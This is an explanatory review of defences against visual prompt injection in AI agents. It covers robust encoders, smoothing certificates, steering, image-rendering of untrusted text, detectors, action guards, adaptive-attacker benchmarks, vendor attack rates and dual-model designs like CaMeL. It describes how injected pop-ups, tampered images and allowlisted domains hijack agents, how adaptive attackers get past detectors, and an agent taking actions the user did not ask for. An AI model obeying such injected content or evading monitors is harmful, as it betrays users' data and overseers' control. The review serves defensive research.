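The large-scale encoder does better than FARE both with and without an attack. It also keeps more of the ability to read text in pictures, scoring 39.0% on questions that test this, compared with 31.0% for FARE and 42.9% for the original CLIP. A larger version scored 42.3%, so a robust encoder doesn't have to make a model much worse at reading. Under attack, however, even the best version in the table answers only about three questions in ten correctly.

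Adversarial training of the whole model does not work if the encoder is weak. When Malik and colleagues applied it to LLaVA with the original CLIP encoder, the caption score on unattacked images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and the scores under attack reached zero. Developers therefore have to start with a robust encoder, which makes the defence harder to add to an existing product.

Robust encoders are trained to ignore small pixel changes, so they are a defence against adversarial perturbations. There is no reason to expect them to stop visual prompt injection, because written instructions change some pixels far more than any of the perturbation budgets used in training allow, and a good encoder is supposed to detect the words.

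### What a certified defence guarantees

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no change below a certain size can alter the result, whatever attack someone later designs. Bailey and colleagues therefore recommend research on such defences.

The most common method is randomised smoothing. Suppose that a program sorts pictures into categories. Instead of running it once, the developer makes many copies of the picture, adds different random noise to each and takes the category that the program chooses most often. A small change to the original picture barely changes the overall collection of noisy copies, so it can't change the vote much. For two categories, the majority result is safe against any change up to size

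R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the strength of the noise, p is the share of noisy copies that give the majority result, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. If σ is 0.25 and p is 99%, then Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 0.58.

R limits the total change to the picture, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value. A colour image of 336 by 336 pixels has 338,688 values. Changing all of them by 4/255 gives a total of about 9.1, nearly 16 times the R in this example. To cover that change with the same p, the developer would need noise with a σ of 3.9, almost four times the whole range from black to white, which would hide the picture. A correct guarantee of this kind can therefore fail to cover the attacks that researchers usually test.

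Smoothing is also slow because it usually requires 10,000 to 100,000 noisy copies of each image, according to *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025). At two seconds per copy, a model running on a single machine would take more than five hours to process 10,000 copies. The paper's analysis reduces the number of copies by a factor of 100 to 1,000, with little loss in the guarantee.

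Free-text answers are also hard to put to a vote, because a vote requires answers that match. A model may describe 1,000 noisy copies in 1,000 slightly different ways, leaving no majority. Seferis and colleagues have a second model group the answers, for example by meaning or by whether they are harmful. The vote is then between groups.

The second model will make some mistakes. If it puts a share e of answers in the wrong group, and the majority group appears to have a share q, the true share is

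p = (q − e) / (1 − 2e)

With q at 90% and e at 5%, p is about 94%. Seferis and colleagues prove that when q is above 50% and e is below 50%, a developer can use q as a safe estimate of p without knowing e.

The proof assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally common, which may not be true in practice. Suppose only 45% of a model's answers are harmless, and the second model recognises all of those but also accepts a fifth of the harmful ones. It will then label 56% of the answers harmless (45% plus a fifth of 55%), and the system will certify that most answers are harmless when most are harmful.

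Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, avoid voting on answers by smoothing the encoder's vectors instead. They average the vectors over many noisy copies of an image. For any change up to size ε, they prove that the similarity between the averaged vectors of the changed image and the vectors of the original is at least

2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ) − 1

S is a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when noise alone moves the vectors less. When S is 0.95 and ε is half of σ, the similarity is at least 0.75. To raise S, the defence adds one small component that removes noise from the image and another that adjusts the resulting vectors. Neither requires retraining the model.

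This guarantee covers the vectors and the tasks that depend directly on their similarity, such as matching pictures with captions, but not the sentences or tool calls that a language model produces from the vectors. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that current guarantees largely do not cover attacks on a model's instruction-following and control.

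The guarantees do not cover readable text because a certificate for a clean page applies only to pages that are almost identical to it. Printing a short line of black text on a white page might change 2,000 pixels from white to black, a change of size 77 compared with the R of 0.58 above. The developer could calculate a new certificate for the page with the text on it, but this would show only that the model responds the same way to slightly altered copies of that page, even if its response is to obey the text.

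### Steering the model back to the user's request

In *ARGUS*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) address instructions written in images by changing the model's internal calculations while it answers. They first trained simple classifiers on the internal vectors of Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open model. At most layers, these classifiers could identify almost perfectly whether the model was following the user's instruction or one in the image.

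Each classifier also gives a direction v that leads from vectors typical of obeying the image towards vectors typical of obeying the user. The defence pushes the model's vectors that way:

a′ = a + αv

Here a is the original vector, a′ is the new one, and α is the strength of the push. A strong enough push stopped the model from carrying out any injected instructions, but it also made the answers to the user worse. Lu and colleagues therefore searched for directions that did less harm to ordinary answers. After the first token, ARGUS also limits the push to the strength needed.

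The complete system steers the model only if it first detects an injected instruction, so most ordinary images don't trigger steering. After the model answers, the system checks again and replaces the answer with a refusal if the model still seems to be following the instruction in the image.

To test ARGUS, the researchers attached a block of printed text to one side of each picture, telling the model to output a random string. They compared several defences:

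| Defence | Injected task carried out | User's question answered correctly, with injection | User's question answered correctly, clean image | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 30.9% | 49.6% | 0 |
| General warning in the system prompt | 10.7% | 38.2% | 42.7% | 0.006 s |
| Instruction to ignore commands in the image | 31.5% | 24.5% | 49.4% | 0.002 s |
| Random noise | 7.6% | 34.3% | 46.8% | 0.001 s |
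| Removing the text with an image editor | 0% | 48.5% | 49.3% | 12.9 s |
| Training the model to prefer the user's instruction | 2.3% | 41.1% | 40.7% | 0 |
| ARGUS | 0.1% | 46.3% | 49.6% | 0.003 s |

The table shows how much some defences reduce accuracy, a figure that is missing for the commercial models. A general warning lowered accuracy on clean images by about seven percentage points, and training the model to prefer the user's instruction lowered it by about nine. Telling the model to ignore commands in the image made the attack more successful. Lu and colleagues suggest that this may be because it drew attention to the injected text. Similar warnings helped considerably on Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so developers can't assume a warning that works on one model will work on another.

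ARGUS had the best combination of safety, accuracy and speed, but the test was fairly easy. Although the injected instructions were worded differently from those used in training, every test image used the same kind of trigger and the same task. Without a defence, the attack succeeded only a quarter of the time. The attacker had no access to the model and did not adapt the attack to ARGUS.

The method also assumes that an instruction in the image competes with the user's instruction. A perturbation that makes the model mistake one product for another contains no instruction, and the researchers did not test that case. Finally, installing ARGUS requires the ability to change the model's internal calculations, which a company that uses Claude or GPT through an API does not have.

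### Turning text into an image as a protection

*Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence in which software turns the text of an untrusted email or web page into a picture of black letters on a white background before the model reads it. The user's request and the developer's instructions remain ordinary text.

The idea comes from an experiment with harmless instructions. The researchers gave six models two conflicting requests, such as to write about a cat and to write about a dog, one typed and the other in a picture. The models followed the typed request between 2 and 300 times as often as the one in the picture. When the only request was in the picture, they almost always followed it, so they could read the words.

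In tests with seven fixed attack templates on ten models, turning text into images never raised the attacks' success rate and usually lowered it. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks involving banking, travel and office work, the rate fell from 29.2% to 7.7% for GPT-5.4 mini and from 83.1% to 41.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The researchers then used two automated methods to develop stronger attacks, including attacks designed for the image version. They also paid seven experts to try to break the defence for a total of 144 hours. For each banking task, they counted the defence as broken if any of the collected attacks worked.

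| Model | Untrusted content as text | Untrusted content as an image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% | 97.8% |

This test is much harder than the ones used on ARGUS and on the defences by Chen and colleagues. The improvement for Claude Haiku 4.5 is impressive, but the two models that were already hardest to attack gained little, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite gained almost nothing.

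How much the defence reduces task success depends on whether the task needs exact text. In simulated customer service, success fell by only 0.9 to 2.1 percentage points. In a software repair test, where one misread character can ruin a change to a program, success stayed at 65% for Kimi-K2.6 but fell from 66% to 56% for GPT-5.4 mini and from 66% to 57% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Images also cost more to process than text, though the total cost at most doubled in the study's measurements.

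This defence does not protect against tampered images, because an attacker's instruction in a picture is already where the defence would have put it. The study still helps explain how models treat text in images. Its results fit the tests by Chen and colleagues, in which plain written instructions performed weakly. But the attacks in those tests often succeeded once the text had been revised, so a weaker tendency to obey such text does not reliably stop attacks.

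The results also seem to contradict the earlier finding by Liu, Zhu and colleagues that models would obey a malicious request in a picture after refusing the same request in typed text. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues point out that refusing harmful requests and following instructions are separate behaviours. Developers have trained both mainly with text, so both may be weaker when the words are in an image. This would make it easier for a malicious user to get past refusals, but it would also give an honest user some protection against malicious instructions in an image.

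Further experiments support this explanation. The researchers compared open models before and after their developers trained them to follow instructions. For Qwen3.5-9B, this training raised the success rate from 2.4% to 69.0% for attacks in text, but only from 0% to 4.8% for attacks in images. The researchers then trained three open models on harmless instructions in images, without any examples of attacks. The success rate of attacks in images rose by 13 to 19 percentage points.

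That result matters for agents that operate a computer from screenshots. Developers have good reason to train these agents to act on what they see, including buttons, forms and written directions. Such training could make an agent more useful but also more likely to follow instructions a stranger has put on the screen.

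## Detectors and tests by attackers who know the defence

A developer can also add a second program to watch an agent without changing the agent's model. A detector inspects the page or screenshot and raises an alarm if it finds signs of an attack. An action guard checks whether the agent's next action fits the user's task. In the earlier formula for harmful outcomes, both mainly lower u, the share of attacks that go unstopped. Several of these defences did well in their developers' tests but poorly against unfamiliar attacks and attackers who knew how the defences worked.

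### Detectors that inspect the page

In *WARD*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small vision-language model to read the user's request, the screenshot and the page's code at every step. WARD runs alongside the agent and usually finishes before it, in which case it adds no delay. Its main training set has about 177,000 examples from 709 web addresses and ten mock platforms. About half are harmless, and many of those contain an added harmless banner or message, which teaches the detector not to flag every notice.

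An attacker can target the detector as well as the agent, because both read the same page. The researchers trained the detector WARD on 10,500 attacks of this kind. Before that training, the larger of WARD's two versions caught 17% to 99% of such attacks, depending on the test, and afterwards it caught all of them. In the final stage of training, the detector and an automated attacker trained against each other.

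Both versions of WARD caught every attack in four collections not used in training, including VPI-Bench, which comes partly from the same team. They raised false alarms on about 0.25% of 7,605 steps in harmless tasks. When an automated attacker had up to ten attempts per case, it got past WARD in 3% to 6% of cases.

Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *SnapGuard*, wanted a detector that needs no large model. SnapGuard sees only the screenshot and runs two checks. The first measures how much the sharpness of detail varies across the picture:

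variation = average of g² − (average of g)²

Here g is the change in brightness at each pixel, and an unusually low result counts as suspicious. The second check extracts the words from the screenshot and from a copy with the near-white areas inverted, which can reveal faint lettering. It then looks for four kinds of phrase: prompts to click, requests for login details, invitations to follow a link and attempts to override the user.

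SnapGuard caught an average of 66% of attacks across eight kinds. It raised false alarms on 14% of harmless screenshots and 4% of other harmless images. GPT-4o, prompted to detect attacks, caught 55% and raised no false alarms, but took 14.5 seconds per image compared with SnapGuard's 1.8.

The averages hide low detection rates for some tampered images. GPT-4o caught 80% to 93% of the attacks in five of the collections, which mostly used readable instructions, but at most 4% in the three collections of altered pixels. SnapGuard caught 75% of altered product pictures when given the picture alone, but only 13% when the picture was part of a screenshot, as it would be for an agent that works from screenshots.

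### Guards that check each action

An action guard may stop an attack without recognising it, because the agent's next step makes no sense for the user's task. Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *When Actions Go Off-Task*, call an action "aligned" if it meets three conditions:

- It serves the user's request and not someone else's instruction.
- It has no unauthorised or unwanted consequences.
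- It could reasonably help to complete the task, even if it is inefficient or fails.

The guard, DeAction, first runs a quick check that approves obvious steps, such as opening the email program when the task is to send an email. A language model then examines the remaining actions more closely. It checks the screenshot for injected instructions, works out what the action does, predicts the consequences and compares them with the task. To save time, it uses short written summaries of earlier steps instead of all the old screenshots. If it rejects the action, it gives a reason, and the agent can propose another.

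The researchers tested DeAction on high-risk cases from the simulated computers that Liao and colleagues built, and on ordinary tasks without an attacker. The arrows show the change when they added DeAction.

| Agent | Attack succeeded | User's task completed under attack | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% → 6% | 44% → 76% | 42.9% → 40.7% |
| OpenAI's computer-use agent | 42% → 4% | 82% → 84% | 26.0% → 30.7% |
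| OpenCUA-72B (open) | 32% → 2% | 48% → 60% | 39.0% → 39.6% |

The guard's reasoning took about a quarter of the time for each step, 7.2 of 28.1 seconds. The guard flagged 16% of steps, and the agent corrected 78% of those after reading the objection. These corrections probably explain why performance on ordinary tasks fell so little.

On a separate set of 2,264 human-labelled actions, the best version of DeAction caught 77% of the misaligned ones, and 90% of its alarms were correct. These figures imply that it flagged about 7% of the aligned actions. Some errors came from misreading what a click at a particular position would do, and others from judging relevance to the task too narrowly.

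### Why the attacker should know the defence

DeAction's tests used attacks that were not designed to evade it, so the results may overstate how well it works. A real attacker can find out which product a company uses and revise a page until the attack gets through. Computer-security researchers normally assume that the attacker knows how a system works, because keeping the design secret is unreliable protection. WARD's developers have published both their code and their models.

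In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences for language models using attackers who knew how each defence worked. The attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. Those defences dealt with text, so the result doesn't show how well detectors for screenshots and guards for actions would withstand such attacks.

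### The AdaptiveVPI benchmark

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (November 2026) uses a benchmark called AdaptiveVPI, which has 360 mock pages, 180 for each of two kinds of agent. A computer-use agent sees only screenshots, and it clicks at screen coordinates. A browser-use agent also receives a list of the page's buttons, links and input fields. Both ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model.

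Each page shows a pop-up over a picture of a real website, such as Amazon or BBC News. The pop-up makes an ordinary-looking request to verify, sign in or grant a permission. Its button leads to one of three harms: a file download, a fake login form or a page that asks for access. The destination appears only in the page's code, whereas the pop-ups in VPI-Bench stated the malicious task. The researchers used harmless files and invented passwords, and the agents never touched the real sites.

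The benchmark measures how far each attack gets:

| Measure | What the agent must do |
|---|---|
| Diversion | Reach the attacker's page |
| Engagement | Click, type or otherwise interact on that page |
| Compromise | Request the file, type something into the login form, or submit the permission |

Engagement and compromise count only if they happen before the defence raises its first alarm or blocks an action. A visit to the attacker's page still counts as diversion even if the alarm comes on arrival. A download has no landing page, so diversion and engagement apply only to the login and permission attacks. Compromise also applies to downloads, so it can be more common than engagement.

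The separate measures prevent an agent's own failures from being counted as successes for a weak defence. With no defence, the browser-use agent reached every login and permission page but stopped without interacting in 15.3% of runs. Three of the simpler detectors raised no alarms on the attack pages, but they would have looked useful in a test that counted every unfinished attack as blocked.

The researchers first tested each defence with fixed pages. Then a language model that knew how the defence worked, but had no access to its weights, revised each page for up to ten rounds. The researchers ran each final page three more times. The table gives compromise rates for some of the defences.

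| Defence | Browser-use agent, fixed pages | Browser-use agent, informed attacker | Computer-use agent, fixed pages | Computer-use agent, informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | – | 92.0% | – |
| WARD, larger version | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| SnapGuard | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| Warning taken from VPI-Bench | 89.4% | 96.7% | 96.5% | 99.1% |
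| Examples of cautious behaviour in the prompt | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| Average of all defences tested | – | 92.0% | – | 91.9% |

When attackers knew the defence, defended agents were compromised on average about as often as undefended agents facing the fixed pages. The attackers' knowledge explains only part of this. It made a large difference against SnapGuard, and against DeAction and the cautious examples on the computer-use agent. Most of the other defences had already failed on the fixed pages, so knowing the defence could help an attacker only a little.

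SnapGuard's low rates on the fixed pages were also weaker evidence than they seemed, because nearly all its alarms came from the check on the picture's appearance. Those alarms do not show that it recognised a deceptive request.

WARD failed on this attack even though it reduced compromise to zero when the same researchers tested it on pop-ups from VPI-Bench. Its developers had trained and tested it mainly on recognisably malicious instructions, and its near-perfect scores did not carry over to attacks that use a sign-in request. Whether such a request is genuine depends on where the button leads.

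DeAction and the cautious examples remained partly effective against the harms they address most directly. DeAction allowed only 43.3% of permission attacks on the browser-use agent, because granting a permission rarely fits a task such as finding a cheap hotel. The cautious examples, which show an agent refusing to enter login details, allowed 46.7% of login attacks on the computer-use agent.

### Retraining and false alarms

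Retraining the larger version of WARD on the new attack pages reduced compromise to 0% for both agents, but it also made the detector flag many more harmless pages. When legitimate notices replaced the malicious pop-ups, the retrained detector flagged 38.9% of pages for the computer-use agent and 76.7% for the browser-use agent, compared with 1.1% before retraining. Its false alarm rate on harmless pop-ups from VPI-Bench rose from zero to more than 40%.

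The retrained detector had apparently learned to flag pop-ups in general. An agent using it would stop at a large share of ordinary notices. The drop to 0% is also measured against the rates for the fixed pages, so it does not show how well the detector would work against an attacker who adapted to it.

DeAction's protection had a similar drawback. On clean pages and pages with an ordinary cookie banner, it raised false alarms in 43 of 60 runs with the browser-use agent and 5 of 60 with the computer-use agent, while the detectors raised none.

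Even a very low false alarm rate can be a problem when attacks are rare. If r is the share of pages that contain an attack, t the share of attacks that a detector catches and f its false alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = rt / (rt + (1 − r)f)

Khodayari and colleagues found injections on about eight web pages per million. At that rate, a detector that caught every attack and had WARD's original false alarm rate of 0.25% would raise about 300 false alarms for each real one. People who receive so many false alarms may ignore the alarms or turn the detector off.

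False alarms are also more likely to interrupt longer tasks. If they occurred independently, a rate of 0.25% per step would interrupt about 5% of harmless 20-step tasks, and SnapGuard's 14% would interrupt about 95%. But successive screenshots of one site look alike, so false alarms would probably be concentrated in fewer tasks.

Attackers can also cause false alarms on purpose. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) altered harmless images so that four guard models wrongly rejected users' requests 78% to 84% of the time. The attacker had access to the models' weights in these tests.

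### How far the AdaptiveVPI results apply

The informed attacker developed every page against agents running on Qwen3-VL-8B. The researchers then took the pages that had worked in at least two of three runs and tried them on two other open models, Gemma-4-12B-it and Muse-Glimmer-30B, with the same defences. Average compromise rates ranged from 84% to 95%, so the attacks do not depend on one model's peculiarities. The rates would have been lower if the researchers had tried all the pages instead of only the successful ones. The benchmark includes no commercial agent.

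AdaptiveVPI also leaves out pixel perturbations. Its results concern readable pop-ups, so they do not show whether these defences would catch an altered product photo.

Ning and colleagues, who developed DeAction, used GPT-5.1 Instant as its guard model with live agents. The AdaptiveVPI researchers tested it with Qwen3-VL-8B instead and ended each run at the first blocked action, so the agent had no chance to correct itself. A stronger guard model might have caught more attacks and raised fewer false alarms.

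Other choices could make the rates understate or overstate harm. An attacker allowed more than ten rounds might succeed more often, but typing anything into the fake login form counted as a compromise, even if the agent had no real password.

### What developers report about their own agents

AI companies test their models against prompt injection before release and publish some of the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. One of Anthropic's cards has separate sections on coding, computer use and browser use, and also covers tests by outside attackers and a live bug bounty, which pays people who find weaknesses. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model's largest gains in agent safety over Opus 4.8 were in resistance to prompt injection.

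The published rates vary enormously, partly because the tests allow different numbers of attempts. In the table, "safeguards" are protections that Anthropic adds around the model.

| Model and test | Who ran or published it | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, browser use | Anthropic, with its own adaptive attacker | 100 per test environment | 8.0% for the model alone, 1.4% with improved safeguards |
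| Claude Opus 4.5, general test | Gray Swan, a security firm | 1, 10 and 100 | 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | Anthropic's system card | 1 | 17.8% without safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | Anthropic's system card | 200 | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them |
| Claude Opus 5, general test | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% |

The lowest figure for Opus 4.5 and the highest for Opus 4.6 measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that Claude became far easier to attack. For browser use, Anthropic measured the share of individual attacks that succeeded. The computer use figures, which VentureBeat reported from the February 2026 system card, show how often an attacker had succeeded at least once by a given attempt. This rate can be high for a persistent attacker even when few individual attacks succeed.

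The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports attack success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the rates would have been 38% for ten and 99% for 100. Repeated attempts therefore helped a great deal, but some targets were much harder than others. In the same test, models such as Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had attack success rates as high as 92%.

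The safeguards around the model clearly help, but how much depends on the test. They reduced the success rate of browser-use attacks on Opus 4.5 by more than four fifths, but reduced the rate for computer-use attacks on Opus 4.6, measured after 200 attempts, by only about a quarter. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts on Opus 4.6 failed even without safeguards. A company that relies on the coding result could badly underestimate the risk of letting the same model operate a desktop.

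Newer results are much better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, no attack on a browser agent running on Opus 5 succeeded in Anthropic's 129 test scenarios. If the scenarios were a random sample, this would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. In tests by Gray Swan, an outside firm, the attack success rate after 15 attempts also fell, from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Because some of Gray Swan's attacks still succeed, "solved" is too strong a word, but the progress since Opus 4.5 appears to be real.

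TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks from GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker. This is OpenAI's lowest figure, but a stranger's image would reach the model through tools or outside content, and attacks by that route succeeded more often.

The security company NeuralTrust highlights two of GPT-5.6 Sol's scores: 1.000 for connectors, which link the model to other services, and 0.910 for function calls (also called tool calls). If the score is the share of attacks that failed, about one in eleven attacks on function calls succeeded.

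Developers are in some ways the best-informed attackers, since they know their own models and safeguards and can test them together. But they also choose the test scenarios and which results to publish. Outside testers such as Gray Swan provide a partial check on this.

The figures above are also grouped by type of task, so they do not measure how often instructions inside images succeed. The models tested now have successors, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The 92% average in AdaptiveVPI comes from small open models with research defences and is based on a different definition of success, so the figures above do not contradict it. A direct comparison would require running the AdaptiveVPI pages on commercial agents with their safeguards switched on, allowing the attacker the same number of attempts, and counting false alarms.

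## Limits on what a misled model can do

Better training and detectors reduce successful attacks but have not ended them. Developers can also limit the damage in case a tampered image misleads the model. In the earlier formula for harmful outcomes, these limits lower the terms for permissions (p) and unstopped attacks (u), but not the hijack rate (h). Ordinary software enforces most of the limits without reading the image, so nothing in the image can change those.

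### Permissions, outbound addresses and isolation

A program that files receipts needs to read pictures and write to a spreadsheet, but not send email. If the developer leaves out the email tool, a tampered receipt can't make the model forward someone's mailbox. Developers can also limit how a tool is used, for example by allowing payments only to people the user has paid before.

Progent, a research system, applies rules of this kind. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports that, with GPT-4o on AgentDojo's simulated tasks, Progent reduced attack success from 39.9% to 1.0%, while the share of harmless tasks completed fell only from 79.4% to 76.3%. AgentDojo's attacks are text, but a rule about tool calls applies in the same way when the instruction comes from an image.

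*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that 16 of 21 systems let users set the limits of what an agent may do, but warns that these limits tend only to widen over time.

Developers can also block requests to web addresses that are not on an approved list, including requests for pictures. This closes the route that EchoLeak used, but a safe list is hard to write. Willison collected several failures:

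- Superhuman, an email assistant, loaded pictures from a Google domain that also hosts online forms, so an attacker could collect stolen emails through a form.
- Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent, could contact Anthropic's own service for developers, where an attacker with an account could receive the user's files.
- Salesforce's list included a domain that had expired, and researchers registered it themselves.

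In each case the software enforced the list correctly, but an attacker could receive data at an approved address.

Isolated execution means running the agent's commands on a separate machine or in a container, a closed-off environment with access to few files. It would have limited the damage in the OpenClaw demonstration, where the agent ran a malicious script. OpenClaw offers containers, but according to Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta*, users have to turn them on, and OpenClaw's documentation warns that they are "not a perfect security boundary". Isolation also doesn't block actions the agent is allowed to take. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if an isolated agent is allowed to send email, an injected instruction can still make it put private data in a plausible message. Someone also has to configure the isolated environment for each new capability, according to Anthropic's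 *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

### Logins and downloaded files

Some older protections work whether a person or an agent opens the attacker's page. A password manager stores each password with the site's domain and doesn't offer it on any other, however convincing the page looks. A passkey replaces the password with a cryptographic key that works only for the domain where the user created it, so there is no password to type into a fake form. These protections don't help if the user copies a password by hand, if the attacker asks for a card number, or if the agent is already logged in.

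Antivirus software scans downloaded files for known malicious code and suspicious behaviour, so it may stop malware after the model downloads it. It is less useful against a harmful command such as deleting a folder, which requires no malicious file. The experiments described earlier did not test password managers, passkeys or file scanning, so their value against tampered images is inferred from how they work.

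### Previews and confirmations

Trail of Bits recommends that software always show users the image as the model receives it. A preview would have exposed the hidden text in the Gemini CLI attack. It would not reveal altered pixel values or lettering too faint to notice, and nobody looks at previews of the images an agent loads while browsing unsupervised.

Trail of Bits also recommends requiring the user's explicit confirmation before text in an image can start a sensitive tool call. This works only if users read the confirmation requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission requests.

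Most of those requests are probably harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

An automated check, now the default in Claude Code for most subscribers, blocked 89% of the same commands. Adding human review would have helped little, since the testers caught only six commands that the check missed. However, Anthropic has an interest in this result because it wants users to switch to the check, and the testers' own projects were not at risk. The check also relies on a classifier, which an attacker can try to fool. Even after improvements, the check missed 7% of the synthetic attacks used by Apollo Research, an outside safety company.

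In a study by Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 participants who did not work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who approved every action individually blocked 59.6% of those seven. They did much better than the coding testers, perhaps because they saw few requests, all in plain language. About a third of them still let the agent read private messages.

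Another group in the study set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. It blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the unwanted actions. Its members chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the resulting requests for unwanted actions. The agent took these actions on its own initiative, so the study doesn't show how people respond to an attacker's requests.

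Unclear approval requests make the problem worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend that requests show whether an action can be undone, and that software not treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may only be tired.

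Asking users to approve a whole plan may work better than asking them to approve each step. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections probably have nothing to do with security, but the difference suggests that people read plans more carefully.

### Separating the model that reads from the model that plans

In 2023 Willison proposed the dual-model pattern. A privileged model receives the user's request and plans the tool calls, but never sees untrusted content. That content is read by a quarantined model with no tools. Ordinary software passes information between the two models.

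Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give an example in which an agent has to send Bob the time of a meeting, and Bob's email address is somewhere in a chat channel. The privileged model writes a short program:

1. Read the channel's messages.
2. Have the quarantined model extract Bob's address.
3. Send the meeting time to that address.

Suppose someone posts a picture containing an instruction to delete files in the channel. The quarantined model can't delete anything, and the program has no step for deleting. But the picture might still make the model return the attacker's address as Bob's, and the message would then go to the attacker.

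*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduces CaMeL, a system that deals with this weakness. CaMeL labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against security rules and allows or denies the call.

Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan before any tool runs. One of their rules is

AG(send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

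AG means "at every point on every path through the plan", and a tainted value is one that comes from untrusted content. The rule forbids any payment whose recipient or amount is tainted, so a tampered invoice could not redirect a payment. It would also stop the agent from paying a genuine invoice, because the recipient and amount have to come from the invoice. For such tasks, the developer has to relax the rule or have a person confirm the payment.

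### Security and lost usefulness

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as stopping nearly all attacks in AgentDojo with "comparable task performance". Later tests in *SecureClaw* (2026) support the security claim but not the performance claim. None of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own design.

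Three other papers, *AgentSys* (2026), *AutoDojo* (2026) and *Kairos* (2026), also tested CaMeL on AgentDojo. *Kairos* reports that CaMeL completed fewer than half of the harmless tasks. The table compares results without a defence (before the arrow) and with one.

| Defence | Source | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL with GPT-4o-mini | *AgentSys* | 30.7% → 0% | 63.5% → 30.0% |
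| CaMeL with GPT-5.4 mini | *AutoDojo* | 6.9% → 1.8% | 77.2% → 52.6% |
| Progent with GPT-4o | *Where Agent Defenses Fail* | 39.9% → 1.0% | 79.4% → 76.3% |
| AgentSys with GPT-4o-mini | *AgentSys* | 30.7% → 0.8% | 63.5% → 64.4% |
| Kairos | *Kairos* | 47.0% → 2.7% | 82.7% → 85.1% |

With CaMeL, the older GPT-4o-mini completed fewer than half as many tasks as it did without it, and the newer GPT-5.4 mini completed about a third fewer, so the loss may shrink as models get better at planning. The newer designs reduced usefulness very little and let only a few attacks through, according to figures from their own developers.

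### Applying the separation to screenshots

Computer-use agents normally look at a new screenshot before each click, but a planning model that must not see untrusted content can't do that. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, solved this by having the planning model write a complete plan in advance, with branches for whatever might appear on the screen, such as a cookie notice that has to be closed. A quarantined vision-language model describes the screen and finds the coordinates of buttons, and ordinary software follows the matching branch. The plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five and four in AgentDojo.

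The paper reports that the system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. This figure comes from 109 tasks that an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete without the separation. With the separation, the agent completed 57% of them when it had five attempts at each, but 28% when it had one. A user who wants a job done once should expect a rate closer to the lower figure. The design also used 1.88 times as many tokens.

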